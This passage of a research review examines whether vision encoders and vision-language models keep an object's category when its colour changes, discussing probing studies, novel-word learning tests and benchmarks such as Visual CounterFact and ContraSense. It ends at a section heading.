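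In the 2026 follow-up, Uselis and colleagues measured additivity across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. *R*² was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. The average cosine between difference vectors for separate properties was 0.09 to 0.12, close to a right angle, compared with 0.32 for the random network. Models with a higher *R*² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The datasets varied shape, size, position and other properties as well as colour, so these results are only indirect evidence about recolouring.

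Perfect additivity might not be desirable. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, with an *R*² of 0.75 to 0.84 for images, and that each object's vector is roughly a sum of vectors for its properties. If both sums were exact, a blue strawberry beside a yellow cup would have the same vector as a yellow strawberry beside a blue cup. Koishigarina and colleagues showed that CLIP's image vectors do distinguish such scenes, so they can't be exactly additive. The departures from additivity that make it harder to recognise a category in a new colour may also let a model connect each colour with the right object.

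### Reading a typical colour from a grey picture

A category vector may also contain information about the category's usual colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, tested whether a model's vectors still revealed an object's usual colour when the pictures had no colour. They collected up to five pictures each of 708 kinds of object and assigned each kind a usual colour from a list of ten, mostly using Wikidata. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness, so that a yellow object couldn't be identified just by its paleness.

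Next they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal vectors. The probe for colour never saw the objects it was tested on. It might learn from grey lemons and daffodils, for example, and then have to say "yellow" for a grey banana. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would score 13.98%. These are the results from the best layer of each size of DINOv2:

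| Parameters | Original colours | Greyscale | Greyscale, brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

CLIP, SigLIP and two other encoders of similar size to the second DINOv2 model scored 40% to 43% in the strictest condition, so a model doesn't need captions to learn this. When artificially recoloured pictures were converted to greyscale, the probes could still identify the object's usual colour but not the artificial one, so they were unlikely to be picking up leftover traces of visible colour.

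The probe could be recognising the object or using something that objects of one colour share, such as texture or material. To find out which, Chen and colleagues trained a second probe to name the object. In about 55% to 65% of cases in the later layers of most encoders, the first probe's colour was the usual colour of the object the second probe named. Colour and identity are therefore connected, but neither fully determines the other.

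This suggests a way a model could lose the category when an object is recoloured. If a classifier uses yellowness as evidence for "banana", turning the banana blue removes some of that evidence and reduces the margin. The study doesn't test whether this happens. It also used separately trained probes for colour and greyscale pictures, so it's unclear whether a model represents "usually yellow" in the same way as "yellow in this picture".

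### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Chen and colleagues also followed this information through three VLMs. They probed each vision encoder before and after it became part of a VLM, and then probed the visual tokens inside the language model. Finally, they asked the VLMs directly about the object and its typical colour. All the pictures were in greyscale:

| | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
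|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical colour** | | | |
| Encoder before VLM training | 43.9% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| Encoder after VLM training | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.9% |
| Inside the language model | 42.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| VLM's own answer | 44.5% | 25.6% | 4.1% |
| **Object** | | | |
| Encoder before VLM training | 65.0% | 64.4% | 73.3% |
| Encoder after VLM training | 26.2% | 7.0% | 71.5% |
| Inside the language model | 59.7% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
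| VLM's own answer | 53.0% | 57.1% | 61.3% |

In mPLUG-Owl, VLM training cut the object probe's accuracy on the encoder from 64.4% to 7.0%, but most of the lost accuracy returned later in the model, mainly in the adapter that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoder had probably kept the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. Someone who probed only the encoder might wrongly conclude that the VLM could no longer tell objects apart.

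PaliGemma shows the opposite problem. A probe could read the typical colour from its language model 43.2% of the time, but the model itself answered correctly only 4.1% of the time. Some of that gap may come from how it interpreted the question or worded its answers. The VLMs' answers about objects aren't directly comparable with the probe scores, because the researchers accepted a range of names for each object. The researchers also didn't ask the same questions about the original colour pictures, so the answers don't give a retention rate.

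A probe can do better than the model because it learns its own weights. In the cup example, a probe trained on all four objects would find weights like (1, −0.75) and classify every object correctly. The model would still use the first coordinate and classify the blue cup as a bowl. The probe's perfect score would show that the vectors separate cups from bowls in both colours, but not that the model's answer depends on that separation.

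*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for counting. It tested two Qwen models on pictures in which the correct number differed from the familiar one. When the models answered with the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one. Later layers then favoured the familiar answer. The study didn't test object names, but a VLM might similarly call a blue strawberry a "blueberry" even when a probe can read "strawberry" from its middle layers.

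A small change to the model can sometimes make it use such information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an extra transformation for matching CLIP's images and captions, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. CLIP became better at choosing captions that gave each object the right attribute, although neither of its encoders had changed.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* does this with CLIP by replacing one object's part of a scene's vector with another's. For a recoloured cup, the researcher could subtract the difference between blue and red from the blue cup's vector. In the worked example, this turns (−0.3, −1) back into (1.2, 1), and the classifier answers "cup" again. If a real model still answered "bowl"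 after the same edit, the colour difference alone would not explain the mistake.

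## Teaching a new word and then changing the colour

A tester has more control over what a model has been taught about an invented word than about a familiar name like "strawberry". If a prompt shows three green cubes and calls each one a "dax", those pictures should be the model's only evidence of what the word means.

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) sorts tasks that put examples in the prompt by whether the answer depends on those examples. A model can answer a question about an ordinary photograph while ignoring them. But the name of a made-up category comes only from the examples, so a model that uses it for the right objects must have learned something from the prompt.

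A newly invented word is safer than an established nonsense word such as "dax". *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies word learning from text, warns that a model's pretraining data may already contain the test words. Psychologists have used "dax" for unfamiliar objects since the 1980s, so the pretraining data may include descriptions of those experiments and their results. "Dax" is also the name of Germany's main share index.

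### What the examples leave open

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a linguist who is learning words from a native speaker when a rabbit runs past. A word the speaker says at that moment might mean "rabbit", "running" or "white". *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) remarks that psychologists' discussions of learning a word from one example inevitably begin with Quine.

A prompt in which every dax is a green cube has the same problem. Several meanings fit the examples perfectly but give different answers for new objects:

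| Meaning of "dax" | Yellow cube | Green sphere | Yellow sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Yes | No | No |
| Green | No | Yes | No |
| Green cube | No | No | No |
| Toy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The yellow cube is the recoloured dax. A model that doesn't call it a dax isn't necessarily wrong, because it may have learned "dax" as "green cube", which is a reasonable reading of the examples. Suppose a box holds one toy for each combination of ten shapes and four colours, and someone picks three examples at random from the toys the word covers, putting each one back. If "dax" means "cube", it covers four toys, and the chance that all three picks are green is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If it means "green", it covers ten toys, and the chance that all three are cubes is 1 in 1,000. If it means "green cube", all three picks are certain to be green cubes. The examples therefore support "green cube" 64 times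 as strongly as "cube", so a learner that still extends the word to a yellow cube must have another reason to favour shape.

A tester can remove the ambiguity by showing daxes in several colours. If green, red and blue cubes are all daxes, the word can't mean "green" or "green cube". A green sphere that is not a dax rules out "green" but not "green cube". *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) examines how well VLMs use negative examples like this one. *MEWL* (2023) instead spreads the evidence over seven pictures per problem, each showing a few objects. The model has to use all of them to work out whether a new word names, for instance, a shape, a colour or a material.

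But examples in several colours are also evidence that colour doesn't matter, so a test that uses them measures whether the model can follow that evidence. A test with identical examples measures how the model treats colour when the examples don't show whether it matters.

### Photographed toys in ten shapes and four colours

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested what models assume when taught a new word. They photographed toys on a white background, from above and from various sides. The toys came in ten shapes, such as cubes, spheres, cones and pyramids, each in red, yellow, green and blue. The researchers took the pictures themselves, so the models couldn't have seen them in pretraining. The models were Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude, in versions that are now old.

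The one-category task shows the model three toys that share a shape, a colour and an invented name. It then shows a toy that matches them only in shape or only in colour, and the model answers yes or no to whether the name applies.

The two-category task sets shape against colour more directly. In one trial, the prompt shows a green cube and calls it "dax", then shows a yellow sphere and calls it "fep". Next comes a yellow cube, and the model has to say what it is, with a best guess if it isn't sure. The answer "dax" follows the shape and "fep" follows the colour. For a green sphere, the answers are the other way round:

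| New object | Answer by shape | Answer by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cube | Dax | Fep |
| Green sphere | Fep | Dax |

Allen and colleagues score the answers as shape choices minus colour choices. A model that always gives the same name, such as "dax", makes one choice of each kind and scores zero. If a model has learned "dax" as "green cube", neither name fits the yellow cube, so the trial offers it no good answer.

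The odd-one-out task uses no new word. It shows the model three to six toys, one of which differs from the rest in shape and another in colour. If the toys are two green cubes, a yellow cube and a green cylinder, choosing the cylinder suggests that the model groups them by shape. This is evidence about how the model judges similarity, but it doesn't show how the model would extend a name.

Across the three tasks, the models had a moderate preference for shape. In both naming tasks, this preference was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions such as "a red cube". The overall difference between photographs and text was statistically significant for every model (*p* = 0.015 for one and below 0.001 for the other two). In the odd-one-out task, Gemini showed the same pattern, but Claude and GPT-4o preferred shape more with text. Only Claude's reversal was statistically significant.

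The models also relied more on shape when a description gave the shape first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when it gave the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat the order as a hint. People tend to mention what is relevant, so a speaker who gives the colour first may mean that colour matters, whereas a photograph shows every property at once. They haven't tested this explanation, but a tester who teaches a word with pictures should still avoid captions like "this green cube is a dax".

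In the one-category task with these reworded descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o never extended the name. They rejected objects that matched only in shape and objects that matched only in colour, as a model would if it took "dax" to mean "green cube". Their shape-minus-colour score was therefore zero, the same as for a model that accepted every object. If the tester had meant "dax" to cover cubes of any colour, these models would have had a retention rate of 0%, but also a false acceptance rate of 0% for green objects of other shapes.

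The wording of the prompts may have weakened the preference for shape. With "dax" as the name, the published templates read "These objects are all dax" and later "Is this object dax?", which makes the word sound like an adjective. Young children extend nouns by shape but adjectives by colour or texture. It is unclear whether VLMs make the same distinction, but rerunning the task with "Is this object a dax?" would be an easy check.

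Allen and colleagues also varied the examples, though they describe the results only for Gemini 1.5. When the three examples had the same shape but different colours, the model was somewhat more likely to extend the name to a new object of that shape. When the examples had the same colour but different shapes, it more often extended the name to objects of that colour. A learner should make both changes, but the researchers call the overall patterns noisy and inconsistent. Showing a dax in several colours is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to ignore colour.

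Systems that learn words don't always develop a preference for shape. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) trained simulated agents on different vocabularies and tested how they extended a new word. An agent that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words favoured colour. A notable preference for shape appeared only when the training vocabulary had 20 shape words and no colour words. These agents were far simpler than a VLM, but the result suggests that the balance of words in a model's training data could affect how it interprets "dax".

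### Whether the example pictures teach anything

A model might also make little use of the example pictures. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) replaced the pictures in its examples with black ones, and most of the models it tested performed about as well as before. The paper concludes that they were learning mainly from the text of the examples.

Ignoring the example pictures can't explain the shape preference with photographs in the dax/fep trial. The prompt doesn't describe the shape or colour of either toy, so a model that ignored the pictures would have no basis for matching the yellow cube to "dax", and its answers would favour neither shape nor colour.

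Larger, newer models seem to make better use of examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of animals shown in unnatural colours. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on these pictures by 18.9 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 15.3 points for the 32-billion version, but only 0.3 points for the 4-billion version. They also report that shuffling the examples' labels barely changed small models' results. A small model that fails to extend "dax" to a new colour may therefore not have learned the word from the pictures. Running the prompt with black pictures would help detect this.

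### Ninety objects and eleven kinds of change

The toys in Allen and colleagues' photographs all have ordinary names, so a model could translate "dax" into "green cube" and continue from there. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, built a test that includes objects with no existing name. Their Novel Visual References Dataset has 19,176 images based on 90 objects, each with an invented name:

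- 30 are familiar, such as a chair with the name "blomwich".
- 30 combine familiar things, such as a boar with a toaster or a lion with bird feathers.
- 30 are new, with designs such as a lopsided hourglass with one chamber partly collapsed.

An image generator made the original pictures. Tür and colleagues then changed each object in 11 ways, with up to 20 levels of increasing strength. Five are simple software edits: noise, size, pixelation, JPEG compression and colour. The other six use generative editing to change the texture, background or artistic style, deform the shape, add parts or remove parts. For most changes, each level edits the picture from the previous level.

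The colour change rotates the hue by an angle that grows with each level. It probably made little difference to the humpback whale and the black widow spider, since these are mostly grey and black. Hue is also circular, so rotating it past 180° brings the colours back towards the originals. The description of the edit gives no angles, so the highest level may not look the most different.

The researchers tested Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked about each object in up to three ways.

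In the naming task, the model sees the original object with its invented name, mixed in with four similar-looking pictures that have ordinary one-word captions. The changed object comes last, and the model fills in its name.

The probability task uses the same pictures but measures how likely the model finds the invented name as the final caption. It was possible only for the three open models, Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Molmo2. Every invented name has three tokens, and the score is the average of their log probabilities:

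score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃) / 3

If the tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the score would be about −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. A model might assign the invented name a higher probability just because the name had recently appeared in its input, so the researchers also measured the probability of the object's ordinary name, if it had one.

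In the rating task, the model receives only images of the original object and the changed one. The prompt names the original, and the model rates whether both images could be called by that name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

### What changed the models' answers

In the naming task, the models used the invented name most for new objects and least for familiar ones. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to give a familiar object its ordinary name. It might call a blomwich a chair even in the original colour, so calling a recoloured one a chair doesn't mean the new colour caused it to reject "blomwich".

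Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that an object has only one name. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) found only a weak tendency of this kind in VLMs. In their basic test, they show a model familiar objects beside an unfamiliar one and ask where the "dax" is. A model that assumes one name per object should pick the unfamiliar one. The two findings are compatible. A model can prefer the word "chair" because it is so common in the training text, without having a general rule that each object has one name.

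Changing the colour had little effect on most models' ratings, which stayed close to 7 however far the hue moved. The exception was Molmo2, which rated recoloured objects below 5. Since 4 is neutral, those ratings could mean either weak agreement or no clear judgement.

Removing parts had a much larger effect. Ratings started at about 6 after the first removal and fell to between 1 and 2 at the strongest levels. Those levels are hardly a fair comparison with a colour change, because the editing instructions remove the most significant parts last, ending with the torso for a golden retriever. The first removal is more comparable, and its ratings differed from those for colour changes by only about one point.

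The results may not carry over from one task to another. The rank correlation between a model's results in the naming and rating tasks was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 to 0.45 for the other four models. A model might rate "blomwich" as an acceptable name for a recoloured object but not use the word when it has to name the object itself.

### Unrelated objects with the same name

Tür and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2-VL would accept a shared name for two entirely different objects, using 1,000 such pairs. They asked the same question as before, so the right answer was to disagree. The model's most common rating was 3, which is only mild disagreement. It gave a 6 in 30% of cases, mostly when the second picture showed one of the newly designed objects.

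If a rating of 6 or more counts as accepting the name, Qwen2-VL wrongly accepted it for at least 30% of the unrelated objects. In a test with equal numbers of recoloured and unrelated objects, at most about 77% of its acceptances would then be correct (100 out of 130), even if it accepted every recoloured object. The unrelated objects were also easy to tell apart from the original, and the dataset doesn't include harder ones that match the original's colour.

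The colour result is still informative despite the control. Qwen2-VL's ratings were near 7 for recoloured objects and most often 3 for unrelated ones, so it usually distinguished between them. Its ratings also fell when objects lost parts, which wouldn't happen if it agreed with everything. But a rating near 7 is much weaker evidence than it seems, especially for the newly designed objects, which are best suited to testing a new category. The other four models had no such control, so it's unclear how much of their tolerance for new colours is a general tendency to agree.

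Each of the 30 participants in the human study saw five unrelated pairs as attention checks, and all of them correctly disagreed every time.

### Whether people accepted the new colours

The human study collected 2,400 ratings, three for each of 800 pairs of pictures, using the same question and scale as for the models. The appendix reports results for colour at eight levels, so people did rate recoloured objects, although the paper describes the study as focusing on the generative edits, which would leave out colour. If the pairs were spread evenly over the seven kinds of change in the appendix analysis, about 114 involved colour.

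Tür and colleagues report that people and models agreed closely about colour. Over the eight levels, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.99 for Molmo2, 0.97 for GPT-4o mini and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so a drop from 7 to 6.8 counts the same as a drop from 7 to 4. Molmo2, the model whose ratings fell most, could therefore have ranked the levels almost exactly as people did even if its ratings dropped much more than theirs at each level.

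People and models differed more when an object's structure changed. By the tenth level, people's average ratings for deformed objects and objects with missing parts had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last level, people also rated new objects two points lower than familiar ones, while the models' ratings for the two were about the same. One explanation is that people can still recognise a damaged chair as a chair, but have only one picture from which to judge what a new object should look like.

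Faulty edits are another reason for caution about these comparisons. The researchers checked 100 pairs of neighbouring levels by hand and found 18 faulty, either because the edit hadn't worked or because something else had also changed. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 27%. Faults can also build up when each edit starts from the last. If 18% of steps are faulty and the faults are independent, only about 14% of ten-step sequences have none (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

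All 100 pairs came from the generative edits, so the 18% doesn't apply to the colour changes, which the researchers made with ordinary software. It mainly affects the results that colour is compared with, because a low rating for an object with a missing part may be partly due to an extra part that the generative editor added by mistake.

A better test of colour would combine the new objects from this dataset with the conflicts in Allen and colleagues' toys. After teaching the name of a green object, the tester would show the same object in blue, a different object in green and a different object in blue, one at a time. A model that has learned the name by shape should accept only the first. If a model also accepts the different green object but rejects the different blue one, colour is contributing to its answers.

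## Testing familiar objects in unfamiliar colours

A strawberry needs no teaching phase, so a tester can simply show the model a blue one and ask about it. What the answer reveals depends on the question, and studies of recoloured objects use three:

| Question | Correct answer | Does the question name the object? |
|---|---|---|
| What object is this? | Strawberry | No |
| What colour is this strawberry? | Blue | Yes |
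| What colour are most strawberries? | Red | Yes |

Only the question "What object is this?" tests whether the model still classifies the recoloured strawberry as a strawberry, because the colour questions already name the object. A language model can even output that strawberries are red without using the picture.

Many studies test whether a model answers questions about colour from the picture or from memory. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), for example, uses outline drawings of 220 objects and colours in anything from none to all of each one. It gives the model the object's name and asks for its colour, to measure how much of an apple must be red before the model calls it red. Wang and colleagues also name the animal when they ask for its colour, but their method of making pictures would suit a naming test. They accepted 120 of 135 colour edits (89%), but only 36% of edits that changed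 the number of objects. They also regenerated the ordinary pictures with an image model so that they would have the same generated look as the edited ones.

### Hue shifts and image classifiers

Earlier researchers tested image classifiers, which can only pick a label from a fixed list, so they could not choose what question to ask the model. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) tested whether changing a photograph's colours could make a classifier pick the wrong label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, including frog, horse and truck.

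They shifted the hue of every pixel by the same random angle but left the value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers) unchanged. For each photograph they tried up to 1,000 shifts and stopped as soon as the label changed. They also shifted the saturation, starting at zero and allowing larger shifts with each attempt, so they tried the more natural-looking versions first.

| Network | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy after the search |
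|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| A network trained to resist small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 also trained on colour-shifted photographs | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The 5.7% is a worst-case figure, because one misclassified colour version out of 1,000 was enough to count as a failure. A single random hue shift changed VGG16's label for just over 14% of the photographs. The remaining 86% or so is much closer to a retention rate, but it slightly overstates retention because about one random shift in nine leaves the hue within 20° of the original.

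Training on colour-shifted photographs raised the network's worst-case score from 5.7% to 69.1%, so its original training data caused much of the weakness. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that a network trained this way may still fail on other kinds of change.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from recolouring the object itself. The shift also recoloured the sky behind an aeroplane and the grass under a horse, and a classifier may use both as clues. The researchers judged from examples that the objects were still recognisable, which is weaker evidence than having people name them. People might also rely on colour more than usual when photographs are this small.

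### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

CLIP can compare a picture with any caption, so researchers could also test how it handles colour. *When are Lemons Purple?* describes an error CLIP makes with objects in their ordinary colours. If a picture shows a yellow lemon beside a purple aubergine, CLIP labels the lemon purple.

The study used 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable and five possible colours, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. CLIP identified the colour of a single object correctly 93% of the time. When two different kinds were side by side, it chose the correct colour for the one named in the text 1% of the time and the colour of the other 93% of the time.

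The paper's explanation is that CLIP picks the caption that accounts for most of the picture. The word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its yellow colour, but not the aubergine. "Purple" partly covers the aubergine, so "purple lemon" fits the whole picture better than "yellow lemon". The paper calls this concept association bias. As the explanation predicts, the bias disappeared with unnaturally coloured objects.

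If "purple" can partly stand in for "aubergine", an object's colour probably also affects how well its picture matches its name. An aubergine recoloured green should then match "aubergine" less well. This could plausibly cause CLIP to misclassify recoloured objects, but the study didn't test it, because its colour questions already named the object.

The bias was much weaker in some models that generate text. OFA, a 2022 model trained only to generate text, gave the right colour for 86% of the ordinary pairs and the other object's colour for 8%. The result for CLIP is therefore a poor predictor of how models that answer in words behave, even if they use CLIP as their image encoder.

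Further training produced a different error. The researchers added a layer that processes CLIP's image and text together and trained it on ordinary questions about photographs, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. Accuracy on the ordinary pairs rose from 1% to 35%, but accuracy on unnaturally coloured pairs fell from 44% to 22%. For about 71% of those pairs, the model now named a colour that neither object had. The researchers suggest that the model had learned which colours objects usually have. A model like this might call a red lemon yellow, but that mistake about colour wouldn't show that it had stopped recognising lemons.

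### Visual CounterFact

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared the two colour questions directly. The colour part of their dataset, Visual CounterFact, shows 575 objects, each in its usual colour and in an unusual one.

The researchers started with a published survey in which people listed the features of everyday things, and kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of people mentioned a particular colour. They then used GPT-4o to identify typical colours for the categories in two large image collections, which brought the total to 622 objects. They searched for photographs of each object on a white background and had GPT-4o check that the photographs showed the right object. This left 575 objects, including 218 animals and 58 fruits or vegetables.

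The researchers chose unusual colours by asking LLaVA-NeXT what colour each object was and picking at random from the five common colours it ranked least likely. They excluded colours too close to the original, such as orange for a red object. A segmentation mask limited the edit to the object, and software changed only the object's hue. Black and grey objects have little hue to change, so they needed separate rules.

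The researchers tested three models with seven billion parameters each. They asked "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?", with the name changed for each object:

| Model (year of release) | "This", usual colour | "This", recoloured | "Most", usual colour | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
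| Janus-Pro (2025) | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Recolouring hardly affected how accurately the models named the colour of "this" object. Most of the errors were disagreements over similar colours, such as gold and orange, so the models clearly noticed the new colours. In a naming test on the same pictures, a model that still called a blue strawberry a "strawberry" would probably have seen the blue.

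On questions about "most" objects, accuracy fell by 40 to 46 points. The models had usually learned the right answer, since they gave it for at least 84% of the ordinary pictures. But when the picture showed a blue strawberry, they often answered "blue". They may have interpreted the question as being about the pictured strawberry, or the picture may have outweighed what they had learned.

Neither explanation implies that the models stopped recognising strawberries. A model could mistake the blue strawberry for an odd blueberry and still get both questions right, by reporting the blue in the image and recalling that strawberries are red. Another model could recognise the strawberry and still get the "most" question wrong. Ranking models by these scores could therefore give a very different order from ranking them by how often they keep the category.

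The scores may also depend on the wording. When Lietzow and colleagues asked what colour an object "usually" is, using most of the same recoloured pictures, LLaVA-NeXT got 21.7% right, compared with 37.9% with the wording "most". Part of that difference may come from the choice of pictures. Larger models did better in the same study. Qwen2.5-VL scored 17.7% with three billion parameters and 55.7% with seven billion, and PaliGemma scored 32.4% with three billion and 44.6% with ten billion.

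A small change would make the question about usual colour more informative. If the tester asked "What colour is this kind of thing usually?", the model would have to work out what the object is before it could answer. "Red" would then be evidence that it had recognised a strawberry, or at least something that is usually red. (The greyscale probes that Chen and colleagues trained also had to find the usual colour without being given a name.)

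An even simpler test would be to ask "What object is this?" about all 575 pairs and calculate the retention rate. GPT-4o checked only the original photographs, so people would first have to confirm that they can recognise the objects in the recoloured versions.

### Competing answers inside the model

To see how the models arrived at their answers, Golovanevsky and colleagues used early decoding. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction. Early decoding takes the vector *h* at an earlier layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

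probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers repeated the calculation at each layer to follow the probabilities of "red" and "blue" through the model.

When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed LLaVA-NeXT a recoloured object and asked what colour "most" such objects are, the usual colour often became more likely in the middle and later layers, and then the visible colour overtook it near the end. When they asked about "this" object, the visible colour was already well ahead by the middle layers. They conclude that the two answers compete, and that the models start with the learned colour and switch to the one in the image.

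The researchers also counted flips, which are points where the less likely colour overtakes the other. These are the results for recoloured pictures and questions about "most" objects:

| | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with at least one flip | 58% | 25% | 11% |
| Average flips from usual to visible colour | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Average flips from visible to usual colour | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

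The averages cover only the pictures with a flip. LLaVA-NeXT best fits the account that a model first favours the remembered colour and later the one in the picture. In the other two models, one colour stayed ahead throughout for at least three quarters of the pictures, and Janus-Pro's few flips more often went towards the usual colour. Early decoding can also miss information, because an earlier layer may store a colour in a form that the final matrix can't decode.

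The researchers then tried to change the answers to questions that a model had got wrong. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for "this" and "most" questions and added it at several layers. Pushing the models towards the visible colour changed 90% to 94% of these answers. Pushing them towards the usual colour changed 46% to 57%, so in about half of these cases the model could still produce the usual colour despite the picture.

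Lietzow and colleagues found nearly the opposite order using activation patching. They ran a model twice on the same recoloured picture, asking once about the visible colour and once about the object's usual colour, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. Vectors that carried the visible colour could change half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than vectors that carried the usual colour. This suggests that the visible colour is the default and the usual colour appears in later layers.

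Answers about an object's usual colour depended largely on a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off this group, which was 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, changed 68% to 96% of those answers to the visible colour. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. In those cases, the model gave the usual colour when it was the right answer, whereas early decoding also covered the many cases where the model failed to do so. Patching is also better evidence of what causes an answer, because it intervenes on the model.

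Both studies tracked only colour words when they used the recoloured pictures. Researchers could find out how a model loses an object's category by asking it "What object is this?" and tracking the words "strawberry" and "blueberry" through the layers in the same way.

### Naming objects in ContraSense

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, do ask models to identify objects. Their benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 examples that break common expectations in one or more of five ways:

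- an object in an unlikely place, such as a boat in a bathroom
- an unusual attribute, such as colour, material or orientation
- an extreme size, such as a cat that towers over buildings
- a physical impossibility, such as a glass of water floating in mid-air
- a state or function that doesn't fit the object, such as a burning ice cube

GPT-4.1 wrote the captions and questions, and an image generator made the pictures. Five people then removed or corrected faulty examples. Each picture shows at least two kinds of object and comes with six questions, each with five options. The questions cover the object's category, its colour, the number of objects, how they relate to each other, whether something is counterintuitive, and what the main oddity is.

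For the full benchmark, the researchers report how often a model got all six questions right. They also report accuracy by question type for a smaller set, which they chose by hand because the answers go against common expectations.

| Model (year of release) | Category questions, hand-picked set | All six correct, ordinary pictures | All six correct, unusual attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B (2024) | 19% | 79% | 38% |
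| DeepSeek-VL-7B (2024) | 32% | 81% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) | 35% | 82% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 43% | 85% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 35% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41% | 85% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 48% | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 46% | 86% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues report category scores for all five kinds of oddity combined, with no separate scores for pictures with unusual colours. A model may have failed because a gorilla was underwater rather than because a lion was purple, so the scores, though they look alarming, don't measure how well the models name recoloured objects.

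The hand-picked set is also small. All eight unrounded percentages are consistent with a total of 63 category questions. If that is the total, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat GPT-4.1 by one answer, and a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

The last column is more useful, although it doesn't measure naming directly. A model must get the category right to answer all six questions correctly, so GPT-4.1 identified the object in at least 59% of the pictures with unusual attributes. The true figure may be much higher, because a mistake about number or position was enough to fail a picture. This minimum isn't specific to colour, since the group also includes odd materials and orientations, and a picture can have other oddities too. The paper's example of an unusual attribute is a black banana, which could be overripe.

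The drop of 27 to 47 points from ordinary pictures cannot be attributed entirely to the unusual attributes. The ordinary pictures show different scenes, and some of their six questions differ, including one that tests commonsense reasoning instead of asking about the main oddity. The models still got that commonsense question right more than 95% of the time on average when random noise replaced the ordinary pictures, so the ordinary scores partly measure common sense.

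The colour questions are another reason for caution. On the hand-picked set, the eight models answered only 27% to 46% of them correctly, while the three smaller models tested on Visual CounterFact named the new colour more than 80% of the time. One likely reason is that ContraSense pictures contain several objects, so a model can assign one object's colour to another. Similar confusion about which object a question refers to may also have lowered the category scores.

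The answer format also caused errors. Most of the models chose the last option, E, less often than they should have, and the scoring software counted any reply without a recognisable letter as A. The pictures seem clear enough, since people got all six questions right 96% of the time.

ColorBench doesn't test naming either, because its robustness questions are about the number and location of objects. None of these studies tested whether a VLM released in 2026 could name a recoloured object, and such results seem scarce. The figures above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they may underestimate current systems.

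### Shape against texture

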